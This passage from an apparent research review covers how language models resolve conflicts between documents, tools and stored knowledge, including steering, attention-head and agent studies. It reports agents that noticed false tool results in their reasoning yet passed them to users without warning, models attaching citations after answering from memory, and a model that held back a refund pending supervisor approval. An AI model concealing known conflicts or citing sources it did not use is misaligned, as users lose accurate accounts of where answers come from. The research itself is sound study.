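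They calculated the average difference in activations between the confident and rumour wordings, using only prompts in which the claim was true. Adding four times this difference to the rumour prompts raised the rate of following the claim from 14% to 76%. Subtracting three times the difference from the confident prompts lowered the rate from 90% to 6%. But these changes were several times larger than the average difference the wording itself produced.

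To see how much the natural difference contributes, Shih and colleagues swapped the amounts of the direction between matching prompts, at eight layers. Their measure was

gap closure = (rise for rumour prompts + fall for confident prompts) / original gap

The result was 68% for Qwen, 56% for Llama and 30% for OLMo, while swaps along random directions did almost nothing. Shih and colleagues describe this as reproducing 30–68% of the effect of authority. However, a perfect swap would score 200%, because each kind of prompt would move by the full gap. For example, if the original rates were 90% and 10%, a score of 68% would mean the two rates moved by an average of 27 points out of a possible 80. The average swap therefore reproduced about 15–34% of the effect.

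That is still good evidence that unedited models use this direction when they choose a source, though much of the effect must depend on other activations. When Shih and colleagues swapped four directions at each layer in Qwen, they reproduced 84% of the effect on average. But in two thirds of their control runs, directions built from scrambled authority labels did at least as well, so it's unclear what the extra directions represent.

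The direction isn't tied to one phrase. Shih and colleagues also varied the credibility of the source, the evidence cited and the degree of consensus. Directions learned from one of these usually worked on the others. The exception was first-person confidence, where changing "I might be wrong" to "I am certain" altered Qwen's choices by only about 1 point.

Changing the subject of the question mattered much more. A direction learned from questions about colours closed only 9% of the gap on questions about what objects are made of, compared with 57% for one learned from the materials questions themselves. When the direction was transferred between facts about US states and facts about countries, it still distinguished high from low authority almost perfectly, but changing it at any single layer shifted the model's choices by less than 4 points.

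The influence of authority also depended on wording that should not matter to a reader who discounts rumours. In the prompts about states and countries, the gap between high and low authority was 45–49 points. When Shih and colleagues added statements that each place was itself, and told the model to output each possible answer unchanged, the gap fell to 7–12 points.

### Moving a direction to other tasks

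*Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (Lou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports a result that seems to conflict with the limited transfer of these authority directions. They compared activations for "What is the capital of France?" with activations for the same question after a false statement that the capital is Lyon. They averaged the difference in activations across such pairs of prompts to get a steering direction, using the layer where the two sets of activations differed most in direction. Steering towards the context also improved performance on questions with retrieved documents, on long conversation histories and on following written rules.

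Both results can hold, because the experiments test different things. Lou and colleagues chose a steering strength that worked well and pushed the model towards its prompt, whereas Shih and colleagues exchanged values that had occurred naturally. The directions also differ. Only one of Lou and colleagues' two prompts contains a passage, so their direction may partly represent the presence of useful text. To check this, they also built directions from supporting and irrelevant passages, and those from conflicting passages gave the strongest control over the choice of source.

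Lou and colleagues also tried Minder and colleagues' method on NQ-Swap, where a name substituted into the passage contradicts the model's stored answer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the method raised the share of answers drawn from memory from 33.7% to 53.5%, but the share drawn from the passage only from 49.4% to 52.3%. Lou and colleagues' own method reached 56.8% and 55.5%. These effects are much weaker than one might expect from the 73–88% pair accuracies, though the two scores measure different things.

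### Heads that favour the passage or memory

In the earlier paper *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) identified attention heads that promote the model's stored answer ("memory heads") and others that promote the answer in the prompt ("in-context heads"). Scaling down a single memory head switched more than 80% of the answers to the one in the prompt. It was harder to make the model favor the stored answer.

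*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) also found copying easier to induce than recall, this time with steering vectors. But on NQ-Swap, Lou and colleagues' steering raised the share of Gemma's answers that came from memory by 48 points, and the share that came from the passage by only 13.

*Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* (2024) ranked attention heads by their importance for answering from memory and for answering from context. It labelled the top 5% in each ranking as memory heads and context heads, which gives 60 of each among the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. Both kinds sit mainly in the middle and later layers, and they carry different information to the last token, where the conflict between memory and context arises. If this is right, a developer could make a model more faithful to its sources by switching off its memory heads.

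However, whether a head counts as a context head or a memory head depends on the type of conflict. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) switched off heads one at a time and recorded which answer became more likely. It tested two types of conflict, one created by substituting a name and the other by a fluent passage supporting the false answer. Half of the most influential context heads in the first type acted as memory heads in the second. The same head can therefore support either source, depending on what earlier layers have passed to it.

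This agrees with Minder and colleagues' suggestion that layer 24 can load either answer. It also means that an intervention developed on sentences like "The capital of France is London" may have the opposite of its intended effect on a fluent document. Fouilhé and colleagues similarly conclude that changing one head may not reliably steer a model.

### Suppressing stored knowledge

Another approach targets the feed-forward networks, which earlier research identified as the main store of a model's facts. In *ParamMute*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how many units in each layer's feed-forward network were active while Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced an answer. In layers 20 to 29, more units were active for unfaithful answers than for faithful ones.

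The labels make the difference in activity harder to interpret. Huang and colleagues asked each question several times without a passage, took the most common answer, and labeled it unfaithful if it contradicted the passage. Because the passages were accurate, the "unfaithful" answers were errors the model already made without a passage. The difference in activity may therefore partly reflect whether the model had learned the fact correctly, and it doesn't have to come from the model ignoring a document.

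ParamMute multiplies the activity of the selected networks by a number λ:

output = (λ × activity of the units) × stored values

Setting λ to 0 removes the feed-forward network's contribution, while setting it to 1 leaves the model unchanged. When Huang and colleagues set λ to 0 in eight layers, the unfaithful answers became less probable. But removing eight feed-forward networks might make many kinds of answer less probable, so this drop is by itself weak evidence that these layers specifically cause unfaithfulness.

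They then trained the altered model to give the correct answer from the passage. An additional loss encouraged the answer to depend on the passage:

loss = max(0, *γ* − log *P*(answer with passage) + log *P*(answer without passage))

If the answer has a probability of 0.8 with the passage and 0.2 without it, the logarithms differ by about 1.4, so the loss is zero for any margin *γ* up to that value. If the model could already produce the answer without the passage, the two probabilities would be almost equal and the loss would stay close to *γ*. This resembles Goyal and colleagues' filter, which removed examples that the model could answer without their context.

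Huang and colleagues report that faithfulness improved by an average of about 6% on their own benchmark and 55% on ConFiQA. These figures measure the combined effect of the suppression and the training. Suppression also applies to every prompt in the same way, whether or not the user wants an answer from the document.

Feed-forward networks also help models use retrieved passages, as well as recall what they have memorized. In *SCoNE*, Kim and Park (2026) looked for units in these networks that responded strongly, but selectively, to retrieved passages. Strengthening five of the roughly 459,000 units in Llama-3-8B-Instruct raised its average accuracy on seven sets of questions from 55.1% to 58.9%. Strengthening random units made little difference.

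On Natural Questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 82.0% when at least one retrieved passage contained the answer, and from 4.4% to 6.8% when none did. Kim and Park count the second gain as robustness to poor retrieval, but a user who wants answers only from the documents would consider it leakage.

### Answers that the model can't copy

Most of these experiments measure which of two names the model produces, often in a one-word reply. Minder and colleagues report that both their fine-tuning and steering worked better when the model could copy the answer directly from the passage.

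They tested this with arithmetic. Given "5 = 9" and the expression (5 + 1) / 2, a model that follows the context should replace the 5 with 9 and answer 5. In Llama, steering carried over to such problems about as well as the instruction did. But the fine-tuned Gemma got 65% of the pairs right with the instruction and only 18% with steering. Mistral got none right with steering, though the instruction had hardly worked there either. The direction may therefore control whether a model copies a stated answer more than whether it reasons from the source.

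The models Minder and colleagues studied are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Lou and colleagues found a similar trade-off in some larger models, but outsiders can't run these experiments on the strongest commercial models because the developers don't give them access to activations.

Scoring replies by the names they contain also doesn't show whether they openly report the conflict. At intermediate steering strengths, Lou and colleagues got mixed or hesitant replies that drew on both sources. Their string matching groups replies that explain the disagreement between Lyon and Paris with replies that waver between the two cities.

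## Agents, tools, code and citations

In many of the experiments so far, the prompt specified which source the model should use. An agent, which is a language model that can call tools such as a search engine or a code interpreter, often gets no such instruction. It requests information itself and receives search results, a number or another model's report. Agents are therefore a good test of whether grounding carries over to new formats. However, a tool result may itself act as a cue, since developers train agents to call tools and use the results.

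### False results from three tools

In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models three tools and altered what the tools returned. In the first task, agents searched the web to answer 418 factual questions, and another model rewrote the search results to include a plausible false answer. For example, results about Germany's chancellor named Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor.

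In the second task, agents summarised papers and novels using five-sentence summaries from a "sub-agent", a second model to which they delegated the reading. One altered summary stated that the Transformer, the design behind most language models, uses convolution instead of attention. In the third task, agents ran code to solve arithmetic problems, and a program multiplied or divided every number in the code's output by a factor between 1.01 and 2. The program also reversed the sign in half of the problems, so a true result of 100 might become 120 or −120.

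The adoption rate is how often the final answer used the false content. The override rate is the same figure for questions that the model had answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. These are the averages:

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
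| Code | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

False search results replaced a correct answer more than half the time. Four larger commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8, did somewhat better on a subset of the search questions, where this happened 33–40% of the time.

Some of this trust is reasonable. Many of the questions were about facts that change, and an agent whose training ended a year ago should usually accept a newer name from a search engine. Each question also had one fixed false answer, so searching again would tend to confirm it. But this doesn't explain the results for facts that can't change. All 14 models knew that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, yet several switched to Albert II after seeing altered search results. The GPT models solved 85–94% of the arithmetic problems unaided and still adopted the false result on 49–60% of those.

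Implausible answers had less effect. When the search results gave an unrelated value, such as "11" as the name of the German chancellor, agents still adopted it 12.6% of the time.

### Noticing the conflict without mentioning it

An agent can report a doubtful result faithfully by adding a warning. In the search and code tasks, only 4.2% of the answers that adopted false content included a warning, or 1.5% excluding one model, Muse Glimmer.

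The agents often seem to have noticed the problem. Yang and colleagues read the reasoning of two Qwen models in the code runs where the models adopted the false number. The reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88–96% of these runs and included the correct value in 64–73%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite mentioned a conflict in 63% of the available reasoning summaries for search, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

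These agents reported the tool's output accurately but did not disagree with it openly, which is the other half of being faithful to a source. A test that checked only whether the answer matched the tool result would miss this failure.

Instructions helped a little. Telling six of the models to verify conflicting results with further tool calls reduced adoption from 75.4% to 70.0% for search and from 40.2% to 30.4% for code, with almost no loss of accuracy when the results were correct. Telling them to compare results with their own knowledge reduced adoption in search more, to 67.6%, but also lowered accuracy by about 3 points when the search results were correct.

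A third instruction told the models to disclose conflicts, and adoption of the false value hardly changed. But adoption is the wrong measure for this instruction, because an answer that gives the false value with a clear warning still counts as adoption.

When models were told to consider reliability labels on search results, adoption was 70.3% for results labelled "Low" and 74.9% for those labelled "High", a small difference given that the "Low" label is an explicit warning about the source.

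Training also helped little. DPO on pairs in which the preferred response resisted a false search result made all three models tested less likely to adopt false results, but by at most 4.7 points. SFT made all three less accurate when the results were correct. The models' activations nevertheless distinguished correct from altered code results almost perfectly, so the problem seems to be how the models use that information.

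### When either source could be wrong

High adoption rates can't show whether an agent has good judgment, because an agent that accepts every tool result also accepts all the correct ones. *MemToC* (Varlamov, Zinnatullin and colleagues, 2026) therefore varied whether the tool was right. It tested five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on 542 factual questions, first without a tool and then with a correct or incorrect tool result.

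The four instruction-tuned models mostly followed the tool whether or not it was right. When the tool was wrong and the model's own answer had been right, they kept their answer in only 6.5–17.1% of cases. When the tool was right and the model had been wrong, they followed the tool in 86.0–93.1% of cases. When both were wrong, they repeated the tool's answer in 78.4–86.0%, although the best response would have been to report the disagreement and decline to choose. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model kept its correct answers slightly more often, in 21% of cases.

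Deferring this much may still be sensible for a weak model. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered 162 questions correctly from memory and 378 incorrectly. If it can't tell which of its answers are right, it will do better by following any tool that is right more than about 30% of the time.

Not mentioning a disagreement is harder to justify. Two annotators read 120 responses that had followed an incorrect tool and found none that did. The prompt asked for the answer in a fixed format, which may have discouraged explanations but didn't forbid them.

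Relying on tools can make a model less accurate. In *Investigating Tool-Memory Conflicts in Tool-Augmented LLMs*, Cheng, Pan and Amiri (2025) had models answer each question once from memory and once with tools. GPT-4o's two answers disagreed on 14.1% of questions. Only the tool-based answer was correct on 7.2% of all questions, and only the answer from memory on 2.7%. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Groq had adapted for tool use, the answers disagreed on 83.2% of questions. Only the answer from memory was correct on 38.1%, and only the tool-based answer on 1.2%, presumably because the model often used its tools badly.

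### The same value in a different format

If agents judge sources by their meaning, it shouldn't matter much how a value reaches them. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false content as a tool result, as information from the user, or under a context header. For search, the models adopted the false content 75–83% of the time, depending on the format. For arithmetic, they adopted it 40.2% of the time when it came from the code tool, but 1.8% when it came from the user and 3.8% when it appeared under the header.

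This looks like a strong effect of format, but a person might trust a computer's output over a number someone typed in, too. The conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools, so the label wasn't the only change.

In a narrower comparison, Varlamov and colleagues presented the tool's value as a retrieved passage instead. Qwen2.5-7B then repeated incorrect values less often, by 35 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 11, while the other three models showed no clear change. Llama also followed correct values less often, by 12 percentage points, so the passage format reduced its reliance on the values without improving its ability to tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

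They also removed a sentence from the prompt saying that the tool could not be called again. The sentence gives no information about the tool's reliability, but without it, Llama followed correct results 9.3 points less often. How often it kept its own correct answer when the tool returned a false result didn't change significantly. A reader could take the sentence as a hint to make do with the result, but this is still fairly good evidence that a detail of the prompt, and not only the task, affects how much this model relies on a tool.

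### Correct notes that agents don't use

Agents can also rely on a source too little. Many agents keep notes from earlier sessions, and *When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested whether they act on those notes. In one kind of task, a customer agreed on a partial refund in one session and renegotiated it in another. The agent later had to issue the refund, and the amount appeared only in the notes.

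When notes were retrieved by similarity of meaning, the GPT-4.1 mini agent received the correct, updated value in 55 sessions and acted on it in 30. It probably acted on the value in slightly more than 30, because the checking program sometimes missed values that the agent had reformatted.

In some of the 25 failures, the agent issued the old refund while still relying on its notes, which often contained both the old and new values without marking which was newer. Sometimes the agent averaged the two values or asked the user. When a language model rewrote the notes as a single summary after each session, the agent completed 70–100% of these tasks, compared with 35–70% with retrieved notes.

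Tasks that required several facts, none of which had changed, are a clearer case. Even with a complete transcript of the earlier sessions, the agent failed to use every required fact in up to half of the sessions, depending on the subject. It tended to act on the facts closest to the wording of the request.

Claude Opus 4.8 failed in another way. With a full transcript, it completed 75% of the refund tasks, while the three models in the main experiment completed all of them. It quoted the remembered amounts correctly but declined to pay and asked for a supervisor's approval, because its only evidence for the amounts was its own earlier messages repeating what the customer had said. The benchmark counts this as a failure, but the agent had reported its source accurately and had a good reason to question it.

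### Code for a library that has changed

Knowledge conflicts arise naturally in programming because software libraries change after a model's training ends, and the new documentation contradicts the code the model learned. In *When LLMs Lag Behind*, Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 270 real changes to Python libraries and asked 11 models, all trained before the changes, to write code for the new versions.

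With only a short description of the change, 74.6% of the programs contained some attempt to use the new version, and 42.6% of those ran without an error. Adding the full documentation raised these figures to 92.9% and 66.4%. Multiplying the two rates gives a rough overall success rate of 32% with the description and 62% with the documentation.

The models had the most trouble with functions that kept their purpose but changed a detail, such as a parameter. Even with the documentation, only 58.2% of the programs that adopted these changes ran. This fits the idea that patterns learned from the old code interfere most when the new code looks almost the same. For two models, CodeLlama-13B and GPT-4o mini, adding the documentation made such programs less likely to run.

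But many of the failures may not involve a conflict. Of the 270 changes, 97 introduced entirely new functions, so the models had no old version to fall back on. In a sample of failures where the model ignored the update, only 16.4% used just the old function. Running the same models on functions that hadn't changed would show how often they write faulty code anyway. Asking the models to reason first and then check their own code raised the share of code that ran from 66.4% to about 74%, so they could find some of their errors when prompted to look.

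In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) falsely told Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters that Python had removed a function or operator the model had just used, then asked for the code again. All three models mostly kept using it. Some prompts described an imaginary language "like Python" without the function, which left little doubt about what the user wanted.

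The same models behaved very differently when answering questions. With a single false sentence in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model named the false winner of an Olympic event 76.7% of the time but the false capital of a country only 0.5% of the time. Larger models relied more on memory for capitals and Olympic winners, but in code the smallest model adapted least. A single tendency to trust the prompt that grows or shrinks with model size can't explain both trends.

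### Citations attached afterwards

Agents often cite their sources, but a citation doesn't prove that the answer came from the cited source. A model can answer from memory and then look for a passage that agrees, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call post-rationalization in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. For example, a citation for Berlin as the capital of Germany looks the same whether the model read the answer in the cited document or already knew it.

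Under one definition, a citation is faithful only if the model received the cited document, the document supports the statement, and the document causally influenced the statement. Ordinary citation checks test whether the document supports the statement. Comparing the finished answer with the document cannot show whether the document influenced it, because that depends on what the model would have written if the document had been different.

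One study tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model built for RAG. The researchers took a short statement from one of the model's answers, added it to another document without any supporting context, and ran the question again. The model cited the altered document in 12% of cases when the document was random, and in 57% when it was relevant but the model hadn't cited it before.

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B with a control in which they planted nothing. In one example, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker and cited an article about Ledger. They then added "Heath Ledger plays the" to a plot summary of a Batman cartoon. The answer stayed the same, but the citation moved to the cartoon. Their measure was

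effect of planting = % citing the passage with the words − % citing it without them

The subtraction matters most for passages that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited all of these passages somewhere in its answer without the planted words and 79–90% of them with the planted words, so the high rate alone doesn't show that the planted words caused the citations.

For relevant passages that the model hadn't cited before, the effect was 9–15% on three sets of Wikipedia questions and 2.9% on a set using web pages. These rates are much lower than the 57% for Command R+, but the models, prompts and scoring all differ.

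Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model with reinforcement learning that mainly rewarded correct answers. None followed the planted words significantly less often than the original model, and one followed them 3 points more often on the web pages. The test could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, so it could have missed a modest improvement.

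It's debatable whether a moved citation shows post-rationalization. The cited passage does contain the planted words, and the prompt limited the model to the passages, so citing it could be a poor attempt to follow that instruction. The model could also have read the answer in the Ledger article both times and cited the wrong number. The test does establish that matching words can determine a citation. Changing the actor's name in the Ledger article would test more directly where the answer came from. If the model still answered "Heath Ledger" and cited the article, it couldn't have taken the name from there.

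A supporting citation is useful to a reader who only wants to check one claim, even if the model found the source after answering. But when the model found it matters for predicting what the model will do next. A model that answers from memory and then looks for a supporting source will have nothing suitable to cite when its memory is wrong, and it may cite something anyway.

### Citations in research reports

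Research agents, which search the web and write long reports, often cite pages that don't support their claims. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents and compared each claim with the page it cited. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39–77% of the claims.

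Raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, which let the models search more, cut the share of supported claims from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The scoring method probably exaggerates the problem, because it applies each citation to all the uncited sentences before it in the same passage, including any that state the model's own inferences. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that an earlier benchmark found citation accuracy of 78–94% for research agents, so the measured level depends on how researchers score it.

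Sometimes the cited page can't have been the source. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a financial report that correctly stated that Synopsys was acquiring Ansys for $35 billion but cited a page that appears never to have existed.

An agent can also have support for a claim but fail to cite it. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced citation errors through three research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports arose with the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were claims that its notes didn't support. In the rest, the notes supported the claim, but the citations were missing or incomplete, or the notes themselves had no citations. These shares are approximate because the automatic judge matched human labels on only 76% of 50 sentences.

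A missing citation therefore doesn't show that an agent invented the claim, just as a supporting citation doesn't show that it used the source.

### Why a single score misleads

Trusting a tool too much and ignoring a good source are different failures, and one system can have both. In *MemToC*, Mistral-7B abandoned 89% of its correct answers when the tool was wrong, but it also failed to follow 14% of correct results when its own answer was wrong. Averaging the two success rates hides this:

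| Model or policy | Keeps a correct answer when the tool is wrong | Follows a correct tool when its own answer is wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the tool | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Never follow the tool | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Mistral-7B | 10.9% | 86.0% | 48% |
| Mistral-7B after SFT | 53.4% | 57.9% | 56% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.2% | 86.3% | 48% |
| Gemma-2-9B after SFT | 26.9% | 91.8% | 59% |

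The SFT rows are for models that Varlamov and colleagues trained on a mixture of correct and incorrect tool results. These rows cover slightly different questions from the others. Both averages rose, but only Gemma improved at both tasks. Mistral mostly learned to distrust tools. Its rate of abstaining when a tool returned an error message also fell by 57.7 points on matched questions, a failure that neither column shows.

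Of the 20 combinations of model and prompt or training method tested, 19 made the model abstain less often, either after tool errors or on questions with no answer. Some of the better judgment carried over to new material. After training only on questions from *FaithEval* and a related science test, Gemma kept 4.6 points more of its correct answers on *MemToC* and followed correct tools no less often. Llama showed no significant gain from the same training.

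Citation scores have a similar weakness, because they don't measure whether an agent found the sources it should have cited. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), a small research agent's sources supported 58% of its cited claims, which was about the best result in the study, but the agent had found only 40% of the papers it should have cited.

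## Experiments that would separate a disposition from a habit

Most studies so far have changed the document, the prompt or the training one at a time, and their results often fit more than one explanation. Six experiments could separate these explanations better. Two need only prompts and documents, three also require training the model, and one requires access to its activations.

### Crossing the cue, the evidence and the conflict

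In the simplest experiment, researchers ask each question in two wordings. One uses a standard cue, such as a "Context:" label and the words "using only the context". The other makes the same request in everyday language. Researchers pair each wording with three documents, so every question appears in six combinations: one document agrees with what the model knows, one contradicts it, and one is the same text with the answer removed.

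If the cue is removed, the model should drift back to answering "Paris" only if its faithfulness is a habit tied to the cue. This applies both when the document names London as France's capital and when it names no capital. Documents that name no capital also separate a grounding disposition from copying, because a model that copies will output some other string from the text. As a control, the same documents should be paired with requests about the real world, such as the one about the pupil's geography test. Without this control, a model that follows every document would look well grounded.

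Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, ran something close to this experiment on six open models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. One of their questions might ask for California's minimum wage in January 2015. The correct passage gives the 2015 figure. The false one presents the 2016 figure as the figure for 2015, and the inapplicable one truthfully gives the 2016 figure for 2016. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without an instruction to use only applicable passages and to abstain if these were missing or in conflict. The table shows how often they gave the response that the instruction called for:

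| Passages supplied | Response called for | Without the instruction | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inapplicable | Abstain | 12.2% | 77.9% |
| False | The false answer | 75.4% | 69.4% |
| Correct | The correct answer | 98.7% | 91.3% |
| Correct and false | Abstain | 1.7% | 44.5% |

The instruction made the models abstain much more often, but it didn't make them follow passages more. They gave the false passage's answer slightly less often when the instruction called for that answer. If they simply had a habit of following the document when told to, they would have given it more often.

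Wang and colleagues point out that the instruction changed several requirements at once, so we can't tell from the table which part of it mattered. The main confound in this kind of experiment is that a cue made of words is usually also a request. One remedy is to show both wordings to several people, ask them which source the user wants, and drop any question where the two wordings get different answers. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar check on exam questions rewritten in new formats, in which annotators judged that 97.8% of the rewrites kept the original meaning.

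The scoring should also give credit for open disagreement. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) recorded which side models took in a conflict and whether they told the user about it. They used 86 questions that all five models reliably answered correctly, and crossed true and false documents with the document's formality, the task's stakes and the subject. They didn't vary an instruction about sources.

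Their results suggest two precautions. As the false documents became more plausible, the share of replies that flagged a conflict fell from nearly all to about a quarter, so the documents in the cued and uncued conditions need to be equally plausible. The models also sometimes flagged a conflict in a true document, so a high rate of warnings about false documents is good evidence only if the rate for true documents is low.

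### Training with one cue and testing with others

To find out whether training creates a dependence on a cue, researchers could fine-tune a model to ground its answers, using prompts that all contain one cue, and then test it on new questions in four conditions:

- **Trained cue:** the prompt has the same label as in training.
- **No cue:** the user asks for an answer from the document in everyday words.
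- **New cue:** an unfamiliar label does the same job, such as "Notes from the client:".
- **Misleading cue:** the trained label is present, but the user wants the model's own knowledge.

A model that has learned a disposition should improve in the first three conditions and stay the same in the last. If it has learned a habit, it should improve mainly with the label used in training and follow the document too often when that label is misleading. The cue should be a label or an invented token, because a phrase like "only from the context" would change what the user wants in the last condition.

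Any change of prompt between training and testing might lower a model's score, whatever the cue means. A second copy of the model should therefore train on the same examples with an irrelevant sentence in place of the cue. *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) used controls of this kind, such as "Answer in English." If removing the irrelevant sentence lowers the score as much as removing the cue does, the drop comes from a general sensitivity to prompts.

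### The transfer ratio, with an invented example

A simple way to summarise the result is

transfer ratio = gain without the cue / gain with the cue

The numbers in this table are invented. They show the percentage of faithful answers before and after training for two models:

| Model | With the cue | Without the cue | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% → 90% | 40% → 70% | 30/30 = 1.0 |
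| B | 60% → 90% | 40% → 43% | 3/30 = 0.1 |

Models A and B would show the same improvement on a benchmark that always included the cue. Without the cue, model A improved just as much, while model B barely improved. Model A still scores 20 points lower without the cue than with it, but that gap existed before the training, and the ratio measures only what the training added.

A high ratio also doesn't rule out copying, because a model that had learned to repeat every document would improve with and without the cue. The ratio therefore needs to appear alongside the result for the misleading cue.

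How certain would these ratios be with 500 items in each cell of the table? If a score rises from *p₁* to *p₂* and each comes from *n* independent items, the standard error of the gain is

√[*p₁*(1 − *p₁*)/*n* + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)/*n*]

With the cue, the standard error is 2.6 points, so the 95% interval for the 30-point gain runs from about 25 to 35. Without the cue, model A gains 30 ± 6 points and model B gains 3 ± 6, so model B may not have improved.

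The error in the ratio combines the errors in both gains:

standard error of ratio ≈ √[(error of uncued gain)² + ratio² × (error of cued gain)²] / cued gain

This gives 95% intervals of about 0.74 to 1.26 for model A and −0.10 to 0.30 for model B. The difference of 0.9 has an interval of about 0.57 to 1.23, so 500 items are plenty to tell the models apart. With only 50 items per cell, the interval for the difference would be roughly −0.1 to 1.9, which includes zero.

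Those calculations are a little optimistic, because test items are often related. The 959 questions in *MisleadQA* form only 489 clusters, such as groups of questions about one state's minimum wage, and its error estimates account for this. Repeating the training also matters, because the same recipe can produce different models on different runs, which can't be measured by adding test items. Wichers and colleagues averaged most of their results over at least five runs.

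### Ceilings and scales

The ratio can mislead when a score is already close to 100%. Suppose another invented model's score rises from 90% to 98% with the cue and from 40% to 70% without it. Its ratio is 30/8, or 3.75, but the score with the cue could have risen by at most 10 points, so the ratio doesn't mean that training worked almost four times as well without the cue.

Real models reach such ceilings. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, GPT-5.5 followed the planted sentence every time when told to use only the document. Further training couldn't raise that cued score, so calculating the ratio would mean dividing by a gain of zero. Harder questions that keep all four scores well away from 0% and 100% would avoid this.

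The choice of scale affects the ratio even when scores are in the middle of the range. Statisticians often measure changes in probability in log-odds, log[*p*/(1 − *p*)], which give more weight to improvements near 0 or 1. On that scale, model A gains 1.79 with the cue and 1.25 without it, so its ratio falls from 1.0 to 0.70, while model B's falls from 0.10 to 0.07. Model A still has the higher ratio, but it's less clear that everything it learned carried over. Researchers should therefore publish all four scores, not only the ratio.

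Wichers and colleagues define nearly the same ratio, which they call *k*, and also warn that it depends on the scale. In a small test, they trained GPT-4.1 mini on replies in particular styles, such as playful or brief, and rated the results on eight traits. Across 32 comparisons, *k* was consistently close to 1, and slightly lower for large effects. So training under one instruction doesn't always produce a habit tied to that instruction, at least for style.

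They also found that the more strongly an instruction produced a trait before training, the less the model tended to learn that trait from training with the instruction in place. They attribute this to the instruction leaving less for training to change. For example, if "answer only from the context" already produces 95% faithful answers, training with that phrase can add at most 5 points. Even if that gain transferred fully, faithfulness without the phrase would rise by only about 5 points. Researchers could then mistake a small uncued gain for evidence of a habit when the model had little left to learn.

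Liu and colleagues published enough data to work out the ratio for something closer to a change of format. They trained GLM4-9B only on multiple-choice questions, then tested the same kind of knowledge in four formats:

| Test format | Before | After | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 47.7% | 53.2% | – |
| True or false | 62.6% | 63.5% | 0.18 |
| Open-ended | 26.6% | 26.6% | 0.0 |
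| Fill in the blank | 24.8% | 22.6% | −0.39 |

The ratios are rough because the cued gain is only 5.5 points. But the share of questions that the model got right in all four formats also stayed at 12.1%. It rose to 17.0% when the training set was the same size but had 30% of the questions in all four formats. Varying the format evidently helped in a way that more training in one format did not. The questions tested the model's knowledge rather than its use of documents, so the same might not hold for grounding.

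### Breaking the link between the cue and the task

Suppose model B's result is real. Researchers would then want to know whether it depended on the cue because the cue had always accompanied grounded answers in training. They could test this by training copies of one model on the same requests and changing only where the label appears:

| Request | Linked training | Randomised training |
|---|---|---|
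| Calls for an answer from the document | Label always present | Label present half the time |
| Calls for the model's own knowledge | Label never present | Label present half the time |

In the linked version, a model can do well by using either the request or the label. In the randomised version, the label contains no information, so the model can do well only by using the request. If both versions do equally well when the label and the request disagree, the link made no difference. If the linked version does worse, the gap measures how much of a habit the link created. Zhang and colleagues' experiment with mismatched datasets concerned when a model should answer, and this one extends it to which source the model should use.

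*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports an accidental link of this sort between a "Context:" label and short replies. Tülu3, an open model, had trained on data-extraction tasks whose prompts contained such labels and asked for replies like "YES" or "NO". Putting 1,500 logic questions into the same style, without asking for short replies, made Tülu3's replies 70% shorter on average and lowered its accuracy by 14%, but had little effect on another model, Qwen2-7B. Tülu3 had apparently learned to be brief when a prompt looked like data extraction, even when the question needed working out.

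They also showed that changing the data can weaken a link. Tülu3's training included about 250 questions with a false premise, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane, and taught the model to reject them. The model then also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. When they trained new models with fewer of the false questions, or with added questions of the same form about real inventors, the models rejected fewer true facts but still rejected over 90% of the false premises.

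A small controlled study shows more clearly how a model can move from a cue to an inference. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) trained tiny two-layer models on invented facts about 256 subjects. Each subject had eight kinds of attribute, corresponding to things like a landmark's country or the year it was built. Eighty "grammar" tokens separated the subject from the attribute, and their pattern indicated which kind of attribute would follow.

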